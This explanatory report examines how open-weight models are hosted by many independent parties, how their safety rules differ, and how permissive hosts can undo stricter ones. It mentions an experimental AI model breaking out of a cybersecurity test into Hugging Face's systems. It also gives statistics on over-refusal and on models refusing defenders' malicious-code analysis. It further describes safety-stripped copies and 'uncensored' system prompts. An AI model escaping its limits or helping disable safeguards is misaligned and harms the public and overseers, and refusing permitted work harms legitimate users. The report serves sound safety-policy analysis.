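# Open AI models on many independent hosts: differing safety rules and how they might be coordinated

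## Who hosts open models, and what rules does each host set?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control. Other developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish theirs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes these models from open source software because most of their developers withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

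A host is any person or organisation that runs an open-weight model, for itself or for others. Its decisions about safety make up its local safety policy. Methods a host can use to change how the model behaves include fine-tuning, system prompts and filters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and others can use it to undo those refusals or to teach the model a minority language. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the host places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it.

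Hosts also compress models through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The model then fits on cheaper hardware, but its quality sometimes drops. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 GB of graphics memory at its original 16 bits per weight and 405 GB at 8 bits. The processors cost roughly $300,000 at 16 bits and $200,000 at 8 bits.

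### The kinds of actor

Developers train the models and release the weights. Many also sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines. A developer can see the traffic on its own service and can change or withdraw the model there. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that outside testers found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

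Hugging Face and Civitai are model hubs, sites where people upload and download model files. A hub can see what people upload and how often others download it, and it can delete files, but it can't see what happens on the downloader's machine. Bengio and colleagues judge that deleting a file significantly hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Hugging Face also runs some models for its customers, so a hub can have more than one role.

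Inference providers run models on their own or rented machines and charge by the token, a fragment of a word. They range from Microsoft and Amazon to very small firms, and a popular model attracts many of them quickly. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page of the price tracker ModelIndex, listed 31 providers for that model four weeks after its release. The cheapest charged $0.018 per million input tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives DeepSeek's own off-peak price for fresh input as $0.15. Requests and answers pass through the provider's machines, so a provider can monitor them, limit their rate and block a customer. Some providers are also the developer's business partners. Amazon shares revenue from Kimi K3 with its developer, Moonshot, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026).

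A routing marketplace such as OpenRouter passes each customer's request to one of the inference providers that offer the chosen model. It can turn away a customer or drop a provider from its list, but it does not run the model, which limits what it can know about a provider's filters or compression. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter's traffic in August 2026, when seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight.

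Self-hosters run a model on hardware they control, such as a hobbyist's desktop or a hospital's servers, mainly for their own use. They can see and switch off any part of the system, and normally nobody else can see any of it. Solaiman and colleagues count this privacy as both a benefit and a risk, because it protects sensitive data but also lets malicious users work unobserved.

### The layers of a local safety policy

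A host makes decisions at several layers, from the model itself to the customer relationship, and only some of these layers come with the download.

| Layer | What the host decides | Does it travel with the download? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which version to run, how far to compress it, whether to fine-tune it | Yes, including the refusals that the developer trained in |
| System prompt | The standing instructions ahead of each conversation | No, though a developer may publish a suggested text |
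| Input and output filters | Which kinds of content to block, and at what severity | No, though some developers publish filter models separately |
| Usage rules | What customers may use the model for | The developer's licence does; the host writes its own terms |
| Account enforcement | Who may sign up, and whom to suspend | No |
| Logging | What to record, for how long, and who may read it | No |

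Safeguards in the weights are therefore the only ones already working when a host receives a model, and that host can alter them. Filters passed on with a model are weaker still. Casper and colleagues think it valuable for developers to release them, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. Hosts also do not always get their copy from the developer. Casper and colleagues describe supply chains in which successive parties modify and redistribute a model, often across borders, so a host may inherit changes made by people it has never dealt with.

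The host also sets permissions for agents, meaning models that can run code or open files. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". The same weights pose different risks in a chat window than on a computer with access to someone's files.

### One model on several hosts

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached three kinds of host within three weeks. It appeared on Moonshot's own API on 23 October 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Until it did, Moonshot decided who could run the model and could have fixed a fault for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues list this kind of staged release as a safeguard because it gives developers time to notice unexpected uses.

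The weights then went up on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Microsoft (2026) announced on 5 November that it was adding the model to Foundry, its cloud catalogue of AI models, at $2.30 and $11.50.

By default, Microsoft filters every model on Foundry except audio ones, according to its documentation for the classic version of the service. The filtering system runs alongside the model and consists of several classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They check both requests and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with the threshold at medium severity, so milder material passes. They also check requests for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's rules) and answers for protected text and code. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, the filters cover text but not images. Customers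 can configure the filters for each deployment, but anyone seeking approval to modify the guardrails on models sold by Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, must submit a registration form.

A few days later the catalogue gained a second copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This one runs on the infrastructure of Fireworks AI, an inference provider, and Microsoft (2026) priced it about a tenth lower, at $2.05 and $10.35. Fireworks has a different policy on filtering. Its documentation entry *Can safety filters or content restrictions be disabled on text generation models?* states that the company adds no restrictions to text models beyond those the original developers trained in. Under that policy, a customer who goes straight to Fireworks relies on Moonshot's training to stop a harmful answer, though Fireworks could still close the customer's account.

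The position of a customer who uses Fireworks through Foundry is less clear, because Microsoft assigns "enterprise deployment and governance" to Foundry. Microsoft also says it has used its own responsible AI standards to evaluate the models Azure sells directly, but has not evaluated open models that come from Fireworks or Hugging Face. The same catalogue can therefore hold two copies of a model, only one of which Microsoft has evaluated.

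Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for a home machine, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash can run on one. Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 350 GB even at one bit each, more than the memory of a very well-equipped desktop. DeepSeek publishes the October version of V4.1 Flash on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence, with ready-made commands for running it. Unsloth, a company that compresses models, offers smaller copies. Its guide, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes a 250 GB version, compared with 508 GB for the lossless one, that runs on machines with at least 128 GB of memory by leaving part of the file on disk. Unsloth reports 88.2% "top-1 agreement", the share of cases in which the compressed model ranks the same next token first as the original does.

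After installation, one command from the download page for Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-GGUF* starts a copy with a chat window in the browser. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026) lists 28 to 114 tokens per second for another compressed copy on an Apple desktop, well above reading speed. A copy run this way is slightly altered, but it keeps DeepSeek's trained refusals until the owner removes them. There is no filter, account check or outside log unless the owner sets one up.

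### Where the developer's role ends

OpenAI states on its help page for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it does not serve them through ChatGPT or its API. It does not help implement or debug setups hosted by users or third parties. It also does not receive the data people send to self-hosted copies unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners.

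OpenAI refuses only technical support for the models and still takes some responsibility for their safety. It trained and tested them for safety before release, attached a usage policy, and accepts reports of violations through a form. Its power to act on those reports is limited, however. In the model card, the document that describes the models and their risks, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release. It adds that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It calls the document a model card instead of a system card because the models will be part of many different systems.

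OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are open-weight filters that hosts can use when rebuilding safeguards. Each host supplies its own written policy, so two hosts could run the same filter with opposite policies. The model classifies content against the policy and outputs its reasoning. OpenAI says the service's developers then decide "how, if at all" to use the result.

### Why hosts want different rules

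A safety rule that is sensible for the general public can hinder people investigating an attack. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted to study the attack with commercial American models, but Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers grant special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

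Medicine raises the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues mention medical note-taking as one use of fine-tuned open models. A psychiatric clinic needs a model that will summarise a patient's account of self-harm, but a filter tuned for the public may block the account, the summary or both. A homework service for children would want a stricter filter than the public one. Microsoft's safety evaluations class descriptions of weapons and guns as violent content, but crime novelists can hardly avoid writing such descriptions.

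The laws that affect a host depend on where it operates and who its customers are. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an October 2026 order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. The order gives hosts that sell to US agencies a reason to drop those models, but it may not matter to a host in Jakarta. Brand and Lambert find it unclear how the order will apply to models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's.

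Privacy affects logging most directly. A law firm may run a model on its own servers so that no outside company holds its clients' papers. But then outsiders also have no record from which to detect misuse, and a fraudster could use the same setup to avoid detection.

Hosts therefore have good reasons to set different rules, and a person whom one host turns away can take the same request to another host of the same model, usually without the first host knowing. The coordination problem is whether independent hosts can keep their local differences while all following a shared minimum set of safety rules, and who, if anyone, could make them follow those rules.

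## How differently does the same model behave from host to host?

Hosts such as Microsoft and Fireworks set different filtering rules for the same model, but few researchers have directly measured whether users get noticeably different answers as a result. Most of the evidence is about related questions, such as how self-hosters set up their machines, what happens when someone alters a model's weights, or how closed models behave when people reach them by different routes. So far, altering the weights appears to change a model's refusals far more than moving the same weights to another machine. The effect of the filters and system prompts that hosts add is less certain, because hardly anyone has tested it on open-weight models.

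### Self-hosted machines that anyone can reach

Self-hosters' machines are normally closed to outsiders, which makes them hard to study. Some machines running Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, are an exception. Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. In *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS describe scanning for these exposed machines for 293 days with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. They found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

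Many hosts did not stay reachable for long, and 36% appeared in the scans only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts generated most of the activity, and about 5,000 of the most capable machines were online 87% of the time on average.

The machines were on 4,032 networks. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. By another, 32% were on large cloud companies' networks and another 32% on telecom or residential networks. The researchers could not classify 16% or 19% of the records, depending on the method. They warn that security teams often cannot identify who is responsible for a machine.

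The hosts' models varied much less than their locations. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common, in that order, whether measured by hosts, observations or days of activity. Nearly half of the hosts had a model in the same 4-bit compressed format. SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion", because accountability is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms that all depend on a few labs. Both the refusals Meta trains into Llama and any flaws in the model therefore reach tens of thousands of machines that nobody supervises.

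The scan also gives limited evidence of the hosts' local safety policies. About 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 hosts, or roughly one in 870, used standard "uncensored" system prompts meant to switch off the model's safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the prompts that machines revealed when queried. These counts of settings do not show how often the machines answered harmful requests.

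The scan detects only exposed machines, so its results are not representative of all self-hosters. It misses anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting and anyone who runs a model behind a firewall, whether a hospital or a criminal. Careless owners are probably over-represented, but the scan cannot show whether self-hosters as a whole are more or less cautious about safety than the ones it found.

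### What varies between paid services

Commercial hosts are easier to compare because anyone can buy access. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied them using data from AI Ping, a service that measures inference providers and routes requests among them. The data cover October to December 2025, when AI Ping listed 29 providers. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, and the paper discloses this potential conflict of interest.

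Their argument is that customers do not buy a model so much as a "service object", which they define as

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model version, p is the provider, and π is the protocol, which is the format the customer's software must use for requests. W is the amount of text the service can handle at once, C is the price schedule, and L is the spread of delays and speeds. R is reliability, including whether software can recover from an error, and t is the time of measurement. A change in any of these makes a different service, even if the model's name stays the same.

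Prices varied least. For popular models, most providers charged within 5% of the developer's own price, although the cheapest host of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash later charged far less than the developer. Speed varied much more, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest. The share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some providers to nearly 5% at others. Some providers accepted shorter texts than others, which can make a service useless for searching long documents. Some returned a success code with an empty answer when a request had failed.

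These differences give customers reasons unrelated to safety to switch hosts. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing among providers cut the bill for a sample of about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests by 37.8% compared with the official price.

They did not measure safety behaviour. Their definition has no term for filters or refusals, although they note that providers may add safety layers, rewrite prompts or fine-tune the weights. They also did not run the statistical tests that can help show which model an API is serving. Their study is good evidence that a model's name does not determine what a customer gets, but it does not show whether refusals vary as much as speed does.

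Tests of ability have also found differences between hosts, some of them accidental. In August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b received a low benchmark score on Azure. According to an explanation from Lucas Pickup of Microsoft, relayed by Willison, Azure was running an old version of its serving software that ignored the customer's chosen reasoning level and set every request to medium. Microsoft then fixed the fault. Moonshot has tested other companies' copies of its Kimi K2 model against its own API, and the blogger smitchaudhary reports that similarity scores were once as low as about 50%, though they later improved. Faults like these could plausibly affect refusals as well, but these tests did not measure refusals.

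### Copies with altered weights

A safety-stripped model is a modified copy of an open-weight model that has lost its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Makers of these copies usually publish them under new names, so a host that runs one has chosen it deliberately.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study from Drexel University, surveyed these copies on Hugging Face up to September 2025. It searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and, after some filtering, found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model. The total is approximate because the search words also included "roleplay" and the study kept ambiguous cases, so some of the models may have been made for fiction and still refuse many requests.

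The study then tested 20 modified models and five originals on 50 unsafe requests involving fraud, disinformation, evasion of regulations and similar matters. GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied, fully or in part. In a sample of 300 answers, its verdicts on compliance matched a human's 99.7% of the time. On average, the originals complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified models with 80.0%.

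These averages come from two different groups of models, and most of the modified ones had no matching original in the test, so part of the gap of about 61 points may reflect which models were tested. One of the five originals, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four complied with 18% or less. Still, the gap is several times larger than the standard deviation within either group (11 or 12 points), so the choice of models is unlikely to explain most of it.

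The modified copies also remained usable. About 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense. Model size had no systematic effect on compliance. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as others with 70 billion, so a self-hoster does not need a data centre to run a model that rarely refuses.

The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, but five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads that the study could track, and 20 received 85.8%. The largest uploader had 1,593 repositories. A hub could therefore affect most downloads by acting against a few accounts, though takedowns would not remove copies already on people's machines.

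The tracked repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because one person may download the same file many times and a host may download it once and serve thousands of customers.

Commercial providers offered few uncensored models in October 2025, when *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. That count is more than a year old, but it suggests that the largest differences in safety are between commercial hosts and some self-hosters, not among commercial hosts.

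### How much comes with the weights

If unmodified weights behave much the same on every host, the developer's training determines most of the refusal behaviour on all of them. Some evidence suggests they do, but the most extensive study of open models supports this only indirectly.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and measured two kinds of mistake separately. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, and harmful compliance is the share of toxic requests that it answers unsafely. The table shows their results for four small models on OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

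| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost unrelated to the rate of giving unsafe answers to toxic ones. Airavata, a model built for Indian users, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. A host that wants a safer service therefore cannot just pick the model that refuses most.

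Within a family of models, by contrast, behaviour changed little from one generation to the next. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, over-refusal rose only from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models kept over-refusal low throughout. Al Hasan and Biswas take this to suggest that each developer's safety training gives its models distinctive behaviour that persists across generations. However, they had few generations to compare, and their results were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The two AI models that graded the answers also disagreed substantially about which ones were harmful.

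*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its five open-weight models ranked in a broadly similar order, from least to most compliant, across different subjects. Compliance depended even more on the subject than on the model. Llama 3.3 complied with none of the requests about environmental crimes, while Mistral Nemo complied with every request for a surveillance design.

Al Hasan and Biswas ran every model in their audit on the same type of hardware with the same software. The audit shows that the choice of weights makes a large difference, but it did not measure the effect of the choice of host. Measuring that would require running the same weights on different hosts.

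Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, compared the same model on two hosts as a check within a study of images. They had noticed that some models refuse harmless questions more often when the user attaches a blank picture, and they wanted to know whether the hosting companies were causing it. They sent the same 100 prompts to Google's gemma-3-12b-it on Amazon's Bedrock service and to a copy they ran themselves with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The refusal rates differed by one to three percentage points across four conditions. Allowing for sampling error, they could rule out a gap of more than 10 points in any condition. The blank picture raised refusals by seven points on both hosts.

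Another open model, qwen3-vl-8b, had a much stronger version of the quirk. The picture raised its refusals of sensitive but harmless questions by 28 to 32 points, even though Zhang and colleagues ran the model themselves with no filter. They call this "a property a deployer inherits with the weights".

The comparison with Bedrock is the most direct evidence that a model's refusals persist when a different host runs the same weights, but it covers only one model and two hosts. The study was mainly about refusals of harmless questions, so it provides less evidence on whether the model refused dangerous ones equally often on both hosts. Its results also can't be assumed to apply to hosts that add their own filters or system prompts.

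The close match for gemma-3-12b-it may not hold for every model. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by the blogger ndurner, reports that security test results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between a consumer graphics card running Hugging Face's software and a data-centre processor running vLLM. Both the hardware and the software changed, so the tests can't show which was responsible.

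### The effect of sampling settings

Even on one machine, a model may refuse a request and then accept it a minute later, because it chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Hosts can set different default temperatures, so two hosts may run identical weights with different amounts of randomness.

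In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random sampling). An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

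Chance alone accounted for much of this. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label from one seed to another. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to small differences in the processor's arithmetic and inconsistency in the judge.

Answers to borderline requests changed most. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Higher temperature did not make the models more compliant overall. Their average rate of full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent.

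Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, a researcher who sends each prompt once to two identical hosts will see disagreements unrelated to policy. Zhang and colleagues found only one to three changed decisions per hundred prompts between their two routes, no more than randomness could produce. This randomness also means that a user with a borderline request may not need a more permissive host, since asking the same host again will sometimes work.

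### What hosts add around the model

Filters and system prompts probably differ most from host to host, since each host adds its own. The best measurements of their effect involve closed models.

Companies often offer the same model in a consumer app and through an API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API in October 2025. GPT-4o then compared each pair of answers. It rated the app's answer more restricted in 18% of pairs for each product, and the API's answer more restricted in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

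Human annotators found a much smaller difference, 6% against 4% for Gemini and 3% against 1% for ChatGPT. With only 100 pairs, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. A third judge, Claude Haiku, gave figures of 78% and 5% for ChatGPT. The apps were stricter by every judge's ratings, but the size of the difference varied too much for any one figure to be reliable.

An outside tester usually cannot tell which layer produced a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested prompts about biological research, found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through other companies' services. It attributes this to Anthropic's whole "deployed access path" because the test could not separate the effects of the model's training from those of any filters around it.

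Open-weight models sometimes have filters in front of them as well. In *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), commissioned by the cloud company Ubicloud, Moonshot's API blocked three prompts before they reached Kimi. The testers excluded those prompts from Kimi's score. They tested each model on only one host, so they did not find out whether another host would have let the prompts through.

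*The name is not the model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the largest gap in behavior between two routes to the same model name. In June 2026, its author sent 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview, both directly and through OpenRouter, at the same time and with identical instructions. A panel of 11 AI graders put harmful compliance at 57% through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

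Nearly all the disagreements involved moderately severe requests, such as those about fraud and hacking. On the 14 most dangerous requests, such as those about explosives and poisons, the model complied twice through OpenRouter and once through Google. If hosts of open models differ in the same way, stricter hosts would mainly stop everyday crime, while most hosts would refuse to help with mass-casualty weapons anyway. But the evidence for this is weak because it comes from one closed model.

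There are other reasons for caution about the 57%. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, so the rates do not reflect normal use. The rates were also unstable. On a simpler measure, a count of the model's own tags for accepting a request, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% in 12 days under the same version label. The author could not see whether the two routes used different weights, prompts or settings. With open weights, a tester can check this more easily by running the original files as a reference.

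None of these studies reports refusal rates for one open-weight model across a range of commercial hosts. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they used only one commercial host and their own machine. *The name is not the model* cites a May 2026 study of 79 models at 24 providers on OpenRouter as documenting safety differences between providers under the same model name. However, it gives none of that study's refusal rates, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is for an open model.

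## When does one permissive host undo the others' rules?

Nobody has measured how much the safety rules of hosts of the same open model usually differ, but we can work out when a difference matters. For some harms, one permissive host adds only the damage its own customers do, while for others it can leave the public almost as exposed as if no host had any rules. The effect also depends heavily on how easily a user refused by one host can switch to another.

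### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone in an area whether or not they helped to pay. They traditionally assumed that the amount of protection is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the total, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when any one person's success wins a prize for the whole community.

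Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems, using a walled city as the example. The city's safety could depend on the total effort put into one wall, on that wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls. In the model, each person gains v if the defence holds and loses c for each unit of effort. When safety depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work and the rest free ride. When it depends on the lowest point, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody gains by building higher than that.

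Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems because nobody can leave the work to others, so people neglect the public good less than they do when efforts add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. Larger groups in similar experiments have done worse, because people who suspect that even one member will slack have a reason to slack too.

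There are two reasons to expect hosts of open models to do worse still. First, Varian shows that each person added to a weakest-link system makes it less reliable if people's costs of effort differ, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. Adding people does no harm if they are all alike, but there are thousands of hosts and they differ enormously. Second, the games assume that every player loses something when the defence fails. A host that serves a fraudster may lose nothing, because the victims are strangers, so its v is close to zero. A fraudster who self-hosts gains from the failure.

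Varian's legal remedy for weakest-link problems is a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls below it pays the others' losses if the system fails. Making people pay regardless of how careful they were does not generally produce the best level of effort. A due-care standard also gives everyone the same target, but it has no effect on a host that no court can find.

### Which harms follow which rule

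Some harms fall on a host's own users, as when a companion chatbot encourages a lonely customer to self-harm. None of the three rules fits these harms well. A careful host protects the customers who stay with it, no matter how careless its rivals are.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, add a "weakest-target" game that comes closer. In its simplest version, an attacker breaks into only the least protected machine. This could describe criminals looking for a poorly secured AI server to hijack. In almost all the settings they examined, players spent more on protection than was best for the group, because each wanted to stay just above the minimum. Hosts could have a similar incentive with abusive customers. A host drives them away by giving them slightly more trouble than its rivals do, but they may carry on elsewhere.

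The harm from spam and ordinary scams grows roughly in proportion to the number of messages sent, so a strict host reduces the total harm even if no other host does anything. A permissive host cancels that reduction only to the extent that users refused by the strict host move to it.

For a few harms, one permissive host is enough to undo the others' rules. If one host's model gave someone workable instructions for making a pathogen that spreads between people, refusals by 999 other hosts would do little to prevent harm, and the user could copy the answer and pass it on. The weakest host therefore determines how well the rules protect everyone. Grossklags and colleagues describe the reverse situation in networks built to resist censorship, where information stays available as long as one machine still serves it. People trying to keep the information online face a best-shot problem, while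 anyone trying to suppress it faces a weakest-link problem.

Requests on the same subject can fall under different rules. One phishing email among millions adds a little to a large total, but the same email sent to an engineer at a power station might be the only one the attacker needs. A dangerous answer may also be only one step in a plan that requires materials and laboratory skill. The weakest-link rule applies most strictly when the model's answer is the only thing the user still lacks.

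### The chance that at least one host is permissive

Suppose that 1,000 hosts run the same model and that each has a 0.1% chance of being permissive about some dangerous request. If the hosts are independent, the chance that at least one is permissive is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

where p is the chance for each host and n is the number of hosts. With 100 hosts the result is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. To keep it below 5% with 1,000 hosts, each host's chance would have to be about one in 20,000.

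A host can become permissive by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes could therefore become a permissive host without knowing it.

The 63% figure assumes that hosts fail independently. If all 1,000 hosts used the same filter, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure could be far lower. The calculation matters little for many existing models, because people have already published thousands of copies with the safeguards removed. It is more relevant to a newly released model, or to one so large that few people can modify and run it.

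### The cost of moving to another host

Not everyone will necessarily use a permissive host just because one exists. Suppose 90% of harmful requests go to strict hosts, which block 95% of them, and 10% go to a permissive host, which blocks 20%. The strict hosts let through 4.5% of all harmful requests and the permissive host lets through 8%, so 12.5% succeed.

Some people refused by the strict hosts may try the permissive one instead, which is an example of displacement. The strict hosts refused 85.5% of all requests, so if half of those users move, another 42.75% of requests reach the permissive host, which answers four-fifths of them. The share of all requests that succeed then rises to about 47%. If only a tenth of the refused users move, it rises to about 19%.

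In general, the share that succeeds is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)(1 − c) + m·s·b·(1 − c)

where s is the share of requests that go to strict hosts first, b is the share those hosts block, c is the share the permissive host blocks, and m is the share of refused users who move. The table shows what happens to the total when either kind of host tightens its rules.

| Refused users who move | Strict hosts block 95%, permissive host 20% | Strict hosts block 99%, permissive host 20% | Strict hosts block 95%, permissive host 60% |
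|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| A tenth | 19.3% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Half | 46.7% | 44.5% | 25.6% |
| All | 80.9% | 80.2% | 42.7% |

When half the refused users move to another host, raising the strict hosts' blocking rate from 95% to 99% prevents only about two successes per hundred requests. Raising the permissive host's blocking rate to 60% instead prevents 21. Cutting the share of refused users who move from a half to a tenth, with both sets of rules unchanged, prevents 27. How hard it is to switch hosts can therefore matter as much as how strict the rules are.

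The strict hosts' rules still do some good. If half the users they refuse move to the permissive host, 47% of harmful requests succeed, compared with 80% if every host blocked only 20%. The advantage disappears only when nearly all of them move.

These percentages are assumptions, and real ones would be hard to get. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track the spread and use of open models because so much of it is decentralised. The example also treats all harmful requests as equally serious and allows each refused user one further attempt, although some would reword the request and try the same host again.

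Users who move to another host after a refusal are also unlikely to be typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the greater concern. Suppose that one refused user in a hundred is determined and always moves, while a tenth of the others do. The overall success rate is about 20%, but the rate for the determined group is 81%. A low average can therefore hide how often the rules fail against the users of greatest concern.

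Moving to a more permissive host can take time, money and skill. A user may have to find one, open an account, pay for it and perhaps accept a weaker model. Users can't run the largest models at home instead. Varian's model of attack and defence shows why these obstacles matter. The attacker gives up if attacking costs more, relative to its rewards, than defending does.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a developer's decision to release weights, with two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers can remove default safeguards, so the safeguards do not reduce what they gain from the release. Opportunists put in less effort, and the same safeguards can still deter some of them. Individual hosts' safety policies probably work similarly, stopping much casual misuse but little planned misuse.

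Commey's model also includes defenders, such as volunteers who maintain software and need a capable AI model to find its flaws. With its illustrative settings, withholding an AI model delays defenders longer than sophisticated attackers, who take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, compared with 1.43 years for defenders. However, opportunists usually have the fewest substitutes, so release can help them most. Each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some assumptions. The model does not cover refusals by individual hosts, but they raise the same difficulty, because a refusal hinders most the person who has no other host to use, and that person may well be an honest user.

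### When the most optimistic judge decides

Some hosts are permissive because they are careless or indifferent, but hosts may also disagree in good faith about what is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that good intentions are not enough to prevent harm when any one member of a group can act for all. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, wrongly expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea for the rabbits to be introduced.

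In their model, an action has a true value V to society, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The chance that somebody acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

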